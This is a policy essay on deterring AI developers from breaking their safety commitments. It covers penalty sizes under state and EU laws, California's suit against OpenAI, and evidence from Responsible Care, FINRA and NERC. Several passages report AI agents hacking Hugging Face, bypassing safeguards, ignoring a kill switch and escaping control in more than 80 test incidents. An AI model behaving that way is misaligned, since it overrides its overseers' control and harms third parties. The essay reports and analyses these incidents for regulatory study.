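Unless a court will enforce it, a contractual fine is credible only up to the value of membership in the industry body. A developer that values membership at $30 million will leave instead of paying a $50 million fine. To prevent this, the body could collect a large deposit from each member in advance and keep it if the member breaks the rules, even if the member then leaves. Developers that trust their own safety teams should be more willing to pay a deposit than those that expect to break the rules.

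Withdrawing a safe harbour works as a sanction only if the company has valuable protection to lose. The threat of withdrawal was enough to make Aristotle give up its children's privacy programme, but SB 53 gives developers almost no protection that California could withdraw.

Government orders can remove the gain from a breach directly. If the developer earned its $200 million by reaching customers two months before a rival, a two-month suspension could remove much of that gain. Making a company surrender its profits is less effective when the order is uncertain. If the chance of such an order is 50 per cent, the developer still expects to keep half of the $200 million, so a court would have to add a penalty of more than $200 million to make the breach unprofitable on average.

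Orders are easier to impose before a model is released, because no hospital or bank relies on it yet. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing work on its most capable models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The injunction would let OpenAI resume work once it accepted the oversight and other conditions, so it would be less disruptive for everyone than a permanent ban.

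Exclusion from public contracts could hurt a developer with a large government business, but it would barely affect one that sells mostly to consumers. It could also leave the government without the best tools for defending its own computer systems. Officials can't easily replace a leading developer because there are only a few.

Personal liability is useful because a fine that is trivial for a company can be painful for its chief executive. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the head of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, a sum that would hardly have mattered to the bank itself. But managers who fear personal penalties may avoid asking for test results they don't want to know. A law could reduce this problem by making a named executive responsible for completing the tests, so that ignorance would be no defence.

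### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain how a regulator can combine mild and severe sanctions in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base because a regulator should use it most often. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. A regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

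If a developer had stopped testing after five days, the regulator would first ask it to do the other fifteen. If it refused, the regulator would send a formal warning, then impose a fine, and finally suspend the model.

A letter alone costs the developer nothing, so it wouldn't stop the developer from skipping the tests. But suppose the developer believes that ignoring the letter would bring a 50 per cent chance of a suspension costing $900 million. Its expected loss is then $450 million, more than twice what it gains by skipping the tests. It therefore finishes them, and the regulator doesn't have to impose the suspension. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators can use gentler methods when companies know they have severe powers.

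A regulator also needs mild penalties to make its severe ones credible. A regulator that could only revoke licences would be unlikely to close a large developer over a report that was two days late, and a court might stop it if it tried. The developer could therefore ignore deadlines without much risk. With smaller penalties, the regulator can respond to minor breaches and build a record that justifies harsher action later.

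The serious objection for AI is that a disaster may happen before the regulator imposes a penalty. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Bonta issued a subpoena in September and sued in November, which is fast for litigation. Tom's Hardware also reports that, in the meantime, OpenAI had to pause training after another agent bypassed several safeguards and failed to respond to a "kill switch". If that agent had caused a catastrophe, a larger penalty in November would have been little use.

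A regulator can answer part of this objection by choosing its first step according to the possible harm as well as the company's record. It could send a letter about a late report, but order an immediate pause if a developer had skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. It can also punish a skipped test before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage of rules about precautions over rules about accidents. Neither approach helps if the first breach anyone discovers is the one that causes the disaster. Where that could happen, a regulator needs to check the safeguards before release, whatever penalties it can impose afterwards.

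### Penalties in AI laws

Three American states can penalise developers of the most capable AI models for breaching their own safety frameworks, and the European Union can penalise them for breaching their safety duties under the AI Act.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | January 2027 |
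| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 for fines on providers of general-purpose models |

The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the Illinois penalties and dates.

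A developer whose single breach violated all three state laws for the first time would pay at most $3 million in penalties. That is far too little to deter a firm that would gain $200 million from the breach. A court could find many violations in one episode, but it would have to find more than 200 under California's law, each penalised at the maximum rate, for the total to exceed the gain, even if the developer were certain to pay. AGORA's text of SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation and doesn't explain how to count violations.

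Legislators considered much larger penalties. The California State Assembly's analysis records that amendments to SB 53 reduced the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million. New York cut its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even those amounts would have been small compared with a $200 million gain.

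SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a better measure. It set maximum penalties at 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts these steep penalties with the new law's fixed cap. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. A $300 million penalty would deter the developer in the example if its chance of paying were above 67 per cent. A percentage penalty also rises with the cost of computing, whereas a fixed cap becomes a weaker deterrent as models become more expensive and more profitable.

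From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one of these models in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This rule resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. At that rate, penalties would take almost 548 years to equal a gain of $200 million.

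The penalty for skipping an audit could also be too low in the first year. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* applies the $1 million and $3 million maximums to a developer that skips its yearly audit. If an audit costs $2 million, as in the earlier example, a developer could save money by skipping the first one. The later $3 million maximum would remove that saving if the Attorney General reliably collected it.

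The states do somewhat better on the enforcer's test. Suing for $1 million is unlikely to drive a developer out of a state, and under the engrossed Illinois text the money goes into a fund connected with the Attorney General's work. However, only one office in each state can seek these penalties, and if it is short of staff or has other priorities, nobody else can collect them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations. California does not, but only its Attorney General can seek the penalties.

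*California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was among the experts who considered SB 53's penalties weak even compared with the EU's. The EU's maximum is much higher, at 3 per cent of annual turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, which would deter the breach in the example if the chance of paying it were above a third. For a developer with $500 million in turnover, it is only $15 million, so even the EU's penalty could fail to deter a small company with a very valuable model.

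The AI Act also comes closer to a pyramid. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model, and ask a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses. Before imposing a fine, it must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give it a chance to respond to preliminary findings. By December 2026 the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, too short a time to judge how willing it will be to do so. A large fine on an American developer could cause a dispute with the US government, which the Commission may want to avoid.

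The RAISE Act and SB 315 had not taken effect by December 2026, so no one could yet have been penalised under either. SB 53 had been in force for almost a year, but California cited two other laws on the front page of its court filing against OpenAI.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers dangers to the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that the models were under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 penalises. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

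Bonta had good reasons to look beyond SB 53, whose penalty section doesn't mention ordering a company to change how it tests its models. In this suit, he is asking a judge to order OpenAI to make such changes and give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The financial penalty could also be larger. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a great many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. At $2,500 each, 80,000 violations would reach $200 million. A company with millions of users could easily exceed that if a court counted every customer who received a misleading safety assurance,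 but it is uncertain whether a court would count this way in OpenAI's case.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet decided the case. The fact that other laboratories have identified the same problem would not make OpenAI's safeguards adequate, but it could affect whether the suit is fair and whether rivals expect to be sued next.

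Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has disclosed. Bonta says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the known incidents. He says it answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes the company's earlier statement that it looked forward to providing information.

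A developer's chance of paying a penalty can depend on its own records. If the penalty for a breach is $900 million and the penalty for hiding the evidence is $1 million, a dishonest company will hide the evidence. To prevent this, the two penalties need to be similar, or courts need to be able to assume that missing records would have proved the breach. SB 53 caps the penalties for failing to report an incident and for failing to follow a safety framework at $1 million each, which is too low to solve the problem.

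The suit is encouraging evidence that a state will act against a company it benefits from. It is much weaker evidence that developers expect to lose more than they gain from a breach, because they don't yet know what a court will order.

### Broken promises as deception

No federal statute penalises a developer specifically for breaking its safety framework. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and the Cato Institute notes that this may allow it to act against a company that breaks its public safety commitments. The FTC has used this approach for years against companies that broke their privacy policies.

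Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, it would have to prove three things about the promise of twenty days' testing:

1. The developer made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead customers.
2. Customers who took the claim at face value were acting reasonably.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their decisions, such as whether to buy the product.

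The FTC doesn't have to prove that a developer meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer was deceived. If the developer advertised twenty days of testing for a model that had received five, the FTC could fairly easily show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers. It could be harder to show that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how well it resists requests about biological weapons. The FTC normally presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, but the developer could try to rebut that. A bank that chose the model partly for its safety testing would be a better example for the FTC than a casual user.

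If the promise was about future conduct, a developer that sincerely planned twenty days of testing and later changed its mind could argue that the statement was true when made. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer left the promise on its website after abandoning the tests, because customers would reasonably take it to describe current practice.

Vague wording makes a promise harder to enforce. The White House accord promises "robust internal controls", and the Cato Institute asks who would decide whether controls are robust. The FTC could probably show deception if a company had no controls, but it would struggle if the company had a small team and a thin manual, because customers could reasonably disagree about what "robust" means.

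Even if the FTC won, the first penalty might be mild. In a first deception case, it usually obtains an order against repeating the conduct rather than a fine, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision left it fewer ways to recover money for customers. Breaking the order is much more expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an FTC consent order on privacy that became final in 2012. A penalty that large could pass the firm's test even for an AI developer, but it came seven years after the order, which is a very long time in AI.

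Like SB 53, deception law gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises. A developer that promises twenty days of testing and does fifteen may face a case, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and does five days may not. Bonta's claim that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading creates a similar incentive under state law.

It would be hard to prove that the risk of sanctions has already weakened any particular framework, because competition also gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises. Some customers prefer firm promises, which gives developers a reason to keep them specific. A developer covered by SB 53 can't avoid the risk by publishing nothing, but it could still replace a promise of twenty days of testing with one of "appropriate testing".

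## What evaluations of voluntary programmes found

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, had almost no penalties in its first decade. It relied on members' goodwill and peer pressure, so its record shows what those can achieve on their own. Chemical companies also had to report their toxic releases to the government, which let researchers check whether the programme worked, a test few private schemes have faced.

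### Why a fair comparison is hard

Suppose half the companies in an industry join a scheme to cut pollution. The table gives the average emissions of a company in each group, in tonnes a year.

| | Before the scheme | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Non-members | 60 | 42 | −30% |

Members of the scheme cut their emissions by a fifth but still pollute almost twice as much as non-members. Neither figure measures the scheme's effect, because members might have cut their emissions anyway because of new laws or better machinery, and they already polluted more than non-members when the scheme began.

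Comparing how quickly each group improved is more useful. Members improved more slowly than non-members, so the scheme doesn't seem to have helped. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the scheme.

That assumption often fails, because companies choose whether to join. A company that already plans to replace its dirtiest equipment gives up nothing by joining, and its later progress makes the scheme look effective. A company whose plant is unusually hard to clean up may join for help or a better image, and its slow progress makes the scheme look useless.

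Adverse selection is a scheme's tendency to attract the members its organisers least want. The term comes from insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are often the keenest to buy a policy. A chemical company that expects an accident or a lawsuit has more use for a badge of good conduct than a careful company does. The badge protects it only while outsiders can't tell the two apart. A related problem, moral hazard, arises if a company makes less effort after joining because the badge has reduced the pressure on it.

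Comparing whole industries doesn't avoid these problems. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that the codes emerged in industries the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy. An industry with a code may therefore have a worse record than one without, for reasons that predate the code.

### Responsible Care without sanctions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

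The association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but the code didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their study.

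King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

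Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. So were large companies, well-known ones and those that depended heavily on chemicals. The programme therefore seems to have attracted both companies with a famous name to protect and companies with a poor record to cover up. In a later working paper, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) gives Dow and DuPont as examples of the first kind and suggests that the programme would probably have collapsed without them.

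Members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. The gap was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly improvement, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. But that analysis estimates the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it might easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other companies.

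King and Lenox found that after Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. One possible explanation is that campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme, in which case Responsible Care may have helped to reduce non-members' emissions. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look effective, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

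The study's main models explain less than 7 per cent of the variation in companies' improvement, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

### Separating the programme from its members

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. To account for the fact that companies choose whether to join, they looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied.

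Suppose local officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there. Dow then has to do some of the work that Responsible Care requires anyway, so joining costs it less. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Economists can use differences in membership that arise this way to estimate the programme's effect separately from the effect of what kinds of companies choose to join.

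One evaluation found that membership of a voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, compared with a statistically equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that what a company does at its plants in one state does not affect its plants in another. If Dow learned a cleaner technique in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, the method would make the programme look better than it was. If Dow moved its dirtiest work to Louisiana, the method would wrongly count the extra pollution as an effect of the programme. The estimate was also different in an earlier version of the paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per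 employee. That version's main estimate was consistent with anything from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The finding that the programme did not reduce pollution by much is therefore more secure than the figure of 15.9 per cent.

The earlier version also identifies a flaw in King and Lenox's data. They had estimated the past size of some plants from the change in output that each plant reported. Plants reported this change inconsistently, so one whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Despite this flaw and the different methods, neither team found that Responsible Care had reduced its members' pollution.

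Other industries' programmes give some idea of why. Lenox summarises a 2003 study he published with Jennifer Nash, which compared four trade-association programmes using data on more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the more polluting companies tended to join, while in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. A polluting company would plausibly avoid a programme that might publicly expel it. But the study covered only four programmes, which differed in many other ways, so expulsion may not have been the cause.

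### Accidents

Responsible Care did better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched each member with a similar non-member, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year. Their presentation of the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counts only accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalisations.

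A single programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and hurts its own workers. A company that wants to prevent explosions will use a competitor's advice on how to do it. Toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so the company may ignore equally good advice on reducing emissions. Trout made a similar distinction between AI failures that drive away customers and catastrophes that mostly harm other people.

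The benefit may also have faded. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a conference draft by Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), found no significant reduction in members' accidents between 1995 and 2010. It suggests that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. A regulator that had recognised Responsible Care for its early safety record would have needed to reassess it ten years later.

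### When certification became compulsory

The programme's critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked its members. In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by other chemical companies, but these did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. Two years later, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, asked members for information that the programme required them to share. Only a quarter were willing and able to provide it.

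In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that every member would have to obtain certification from independent auditors, the kind of outside checking that researchers had recommended. Audits began in 2005, and all members had to complete their first by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions with the change at other chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. In the sample of 821 plants, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their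 frequency or severity.

These findings give a regulator no reason to assume that an auditor's certificate means less harm. Certification could still have had a benefit too small to detect, given the variation between plants.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, members had to show that they had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them. The standard didn't specify how much a plant could emit. A company with excellent paperwork could therefore pass even if its goals were modest and its plant polluted heavily. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors measured the pollution itself.

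In 1988 government rules covered 13 per cent of the activities that Responsible Care required, but by 2002 they covered 75 per cent. Auditors who confirmed that a member carried out these activities were therefore often confirming that it did what the law required of every chemical company.

Certification of management systems has had better results elsewhere. The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic studies of that standard found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others. Companies usually choose to get an ISO 14001 certificate, whereas Responsible Care imposed certification on its existing members, including those that had joined to improve their image. The better results under ISO 14001 may therefore partly reflect the kind of company that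 seeks certification, although both studies tried to account for this.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King writes that more effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, have clear and impartial checks on compliance, and provide forums for negotiating new rules. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care to achieve its promise. The studies of certification don't support this favourable view. Responsible Care acquired impartial checks, but such checks achieve little if the rules are lax and members expect no penalty for breaking them.

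The outside audits in the White House accord on AI could have the same weakness. If the auditor only confirms that the company has a safety team, a manual and regular meetings, the assessment will resemble a Responsible Care certificate. An audit would be more informative if the auditor tried to get past the safeguards and reported how often the attempts succeeded.

### British schemes and an alcohol pledge

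A single programme may be unusual. In 2015 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a conservation charity, reviewed 161 voluntary schemes in the United Kingdom, on subjects from the environment to public health. It assessed whether each scheme set ambitious targets, whether it met them, and whether enough companies took part. More than 80 per cent of the schemes performed poorly on at least one of these measures.

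That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a scheme could do well on two measures and still count as a failure. If every scheme had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests, only about 22 per cent would pass all three and 78 per cent would fail at least one. The RSPB also campaigns for stronger environmental law, so it had an interest in finding that voluntary schemes fall short. Its three measures are still good ones, because a scheme needs to do reasonably well on all of them. The public may gain very little if every member meets an easy target, or if only a third of the industry meets a hard one.

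Even when members meet a target, the scheme may not be the reason. In 2012 British drinks companies and retailers promised the government to remove a billion units of alcohol (a unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol) from the market by the end of 2015, mainly by selling weaker drinks. The Department of Health reported in 2014 that they had already removed 1.3 billion. John Holmes and colleagues at the University of Sheffield replied in the *BMJ* that the department's analysis was flawed and couldn't support that conclusion.

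As with the chemical industry's falling emissions, the department could credit the pledge only if it knew what would have happened without it, in this case how much alcohol the companies would have sold. British people had been drinking less for several years before the pledge, and brewers had another reason to weaken their beer because the tax on it rises with its strength. Cécile Knai and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine examined what companies had promised under the wider programme of alcohol pledges, and concluded in 2015 that most had probably committed to things they would have done anyway.

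Before recognising a scheme, a regulator can reduce this problem by asking companies to forecast what would happen without it. If drinks companies had published such a forecast in 2011, outsiders could have compared it with the alcohol sales that followed. The companies would have had a reason to exaggerate, so the regulator would have needed to check the forecast against the existing trend.

Researchers can also disagree about a single programme. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, which invited companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals voluntarily. The surveys of earlier research by Vidovic and colleagues and by Li and colleagues list several studies that found the programme effective and several that found it ineffective. A regulator that read only one of these studies could become very confident in either view.

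### Inspections and threats

Responsible Care's early record suggests that voluntary rules need some outside pressure, but a 2010 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that one kind of pressure helped and another didn't.

Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, companies could receive lower penalties if they looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Plants that used the policy were in effect promising to police themselves, and Short and Toffel asked which of them went on to comply better with the law.

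Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

The first two findings can both be true because the pressure comes at different times and has different effects. Inspections continue after a plant makes its promise, so a plant that breaks it may be caught. Inspecting competitors also reassures the plant's managers that they won't lose business by obeying the rules. A threat made before the promise affects who promises and why. It can bring in managers who want only to make the threat go away, and who may lose interest once they have signed.

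A threat can therefore lead companies to keep more promises but a smaller share of them. Suppose that without a threat, 20 plants promise to police themselves and 16 do so. With a threat, another 50 plants promise and 14 of them follow through. The number of kept promises rises from 16 to 30, but the share falls from 80 per cent to 43 per cent. The regulator is better off with the threat, unless it mistakes all 70 promises for good behaviour and stops inspecting.

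Short and Toffel favour another explanation, that an explicit threat weakens people's sense that they ought to obey. A manager who would have looked for violations out of conscience may start to treat the search as a bargain with the EPA and do only what it requires. If that happened at enough of the 16 willing plants, the threat would do less good or even harm. The two explanations are hard to separate because the EPA didn't choose at random which plants to threaten.

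The study doesn't contradict the economic models in which the prospect of regulation makes industries write better rules, because those models are about why companies make promises, and Short and Toffel studied whether companies keep them. Their results fit reasonably well with Braithwaite's advice to begin with persuasion and keep severe penalties in reserve, provided that the regulator continues to inspect. They also fit the contrast that King and Lenox draw between Responsible Care and the nuclear industry's INPO, which had a regulator monitoring the same plants.

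The finding about plants with poor records weakens the case for using self-regulation to reform bad companies. A voluntary scheme may attract such companies, as Responsible Care did, but they are the members least likely to do what they promised. A regulator that recognises a scheme should therefore not cut inspections equally for every member. It could first reduce them for companies that had obeyed the law for several years, and make the others earn the same treatment.

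### AI companies' promises to the White House

AI companies have a short record with voluntary programmes. In July 2023 seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, helping people identify AI-generated content, and protecting model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

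Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

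A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and said nothing about it. Some silence is sensible, because a detailed description could help a thief. An independent security firm could avoid that risk by examining the protections in private and publishing only whether they met a stated standard.

High scores should also be read cautiously because, like the ratings of frameworks, they don't measure how well a company does its safety work. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a year after the company came first.

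The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it didn't compare signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed or score their conduct before 2023. OpenAI, for instance, had already brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before it signed. If a company receives credit for something it was already doing, its score is no better evidence of the commitments' effect than the fall in alcohol sales was of the effect of the drinks companies' pledge.

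Better studies of AI schemes would need better data. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions reports from thousands of plants, and warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so one unusual company could change a study's result, and catastrophes are too rare to compare.

Researchers could learn more from frequent, smaller events, such as a model getting past a safeguard during testing. From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents developers report under SB 53. But the summary will combine the reports and leave out company names, so nobody can use it to compare developers that follow a scheme with those that don't.

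## Self-regulatory bodies under a public supervisor

The association that ran Responsible Care answered only to its members. A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) also answers to a government agency, which approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Firms have to join, and the rules have the force of law. This gives private rules more power than any other kind of recognition does, so the supervisor matters a great deal.

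In 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, backed a publicly supervised self-regulatory body for AI. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### One rule and one violation at FINRA

A broker who has looked after an elderly client's savings for years may be able to persuade her to leave him money. In 2019 FINRA asked for public comment on a rule against this. It then sent the rule to the SEC, which also invited comments and had to decide whether the rule was consistent with securities law. The SEC approved it in 2020. Since February 2021, a broker has had to refuse a bequest from a client outside his immediate family unless his firm has approved it in writing.

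The whole process took more than a year, but minor changes are much faster. Thomas explains that they take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and that the SEC then has sixty days to reverse them. An AI body could update a benchmark the same way.

The SEC itself could also have changed the rule about bequests. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules, though it rarely does so.

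Suppose a broker helps an 82-year-old client rewrite her will and inherits $300,000 without telling his firm. FINRA's examiners visit the firm, ask for its records and find emails about the will. FINRA can demand more documents and question the broker under oath, and it can bar him from the industry if he refuses. He can accept the findings and settle, or contest them before a FINRA hearing panel. Say the panel fines him $20,000 and suspends him for a year.

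He can appeal to a higher panel within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC looks at the evidence for itself and can reduce or cancel a penalty but can't increase it. His firm may face its own case if its managers saw the emails and did nothing.

The SEC can discipline FINRA itself by censuring it, limiting its activities, removing its directors or revoking its registration. In 2011 the SEC found that the head of FINRA's Kansas City office had someone alter the minutes of staff meetings hours before SEC inspectors received them. This was the third such incident in eight years at FINRA or its predecessor. The SEC ordered FINRA to hire an independent consultant and improve its procedures, a mild response to a third offence. The threat to revoke FINRA's registration isn't very credible, because doing so would leave the SEC with more than 3,000 firms to regulate.

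The SEC began with less power than this. The 1934 securities law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, according to the Cato Institute. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation fell short often enough that Congress extended the SEC's control over rules and discipline in 1975.

### The electric grid

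In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress made reliability standards for the grid compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an SRO, writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject and can send back a standard it considers poor. Unlike the SEC, it can't write or edit standards itself.

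FERC used this power after gunmen attacked a substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013. In March 2014 it gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. But the draft covered only sites whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC thought the word might exclude too many sites. In November it approved the standard and directed NERC to remove the word, whereas the SEC could have deleted it itself.

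The statute lets FERC enforce its orders by taking action against NERC, so Thomas overstates the problem in saying that FERC can't impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately to an order. However, FERC can't write the missing standard itself.

A supervisor also has to use its powers. In February 2011 cold weather disabled power plants in Texas and neighbouring states. Federal and NERC staff recommended that plants prepare better for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. Ten years later another storm left millions of Texans without power, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved binding requirements in August 2021. FERC can't write standards itself, but it could have ordered NERC to propose them after the first storm.

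For AI, Thomas would combine the two models. The supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule by a fixed deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. He expects the industry would rather write the rule itself. Without the threat of an imposed rule, he thinks the industry's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

### Two failures in finance

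In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied, dealers hardly ever used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

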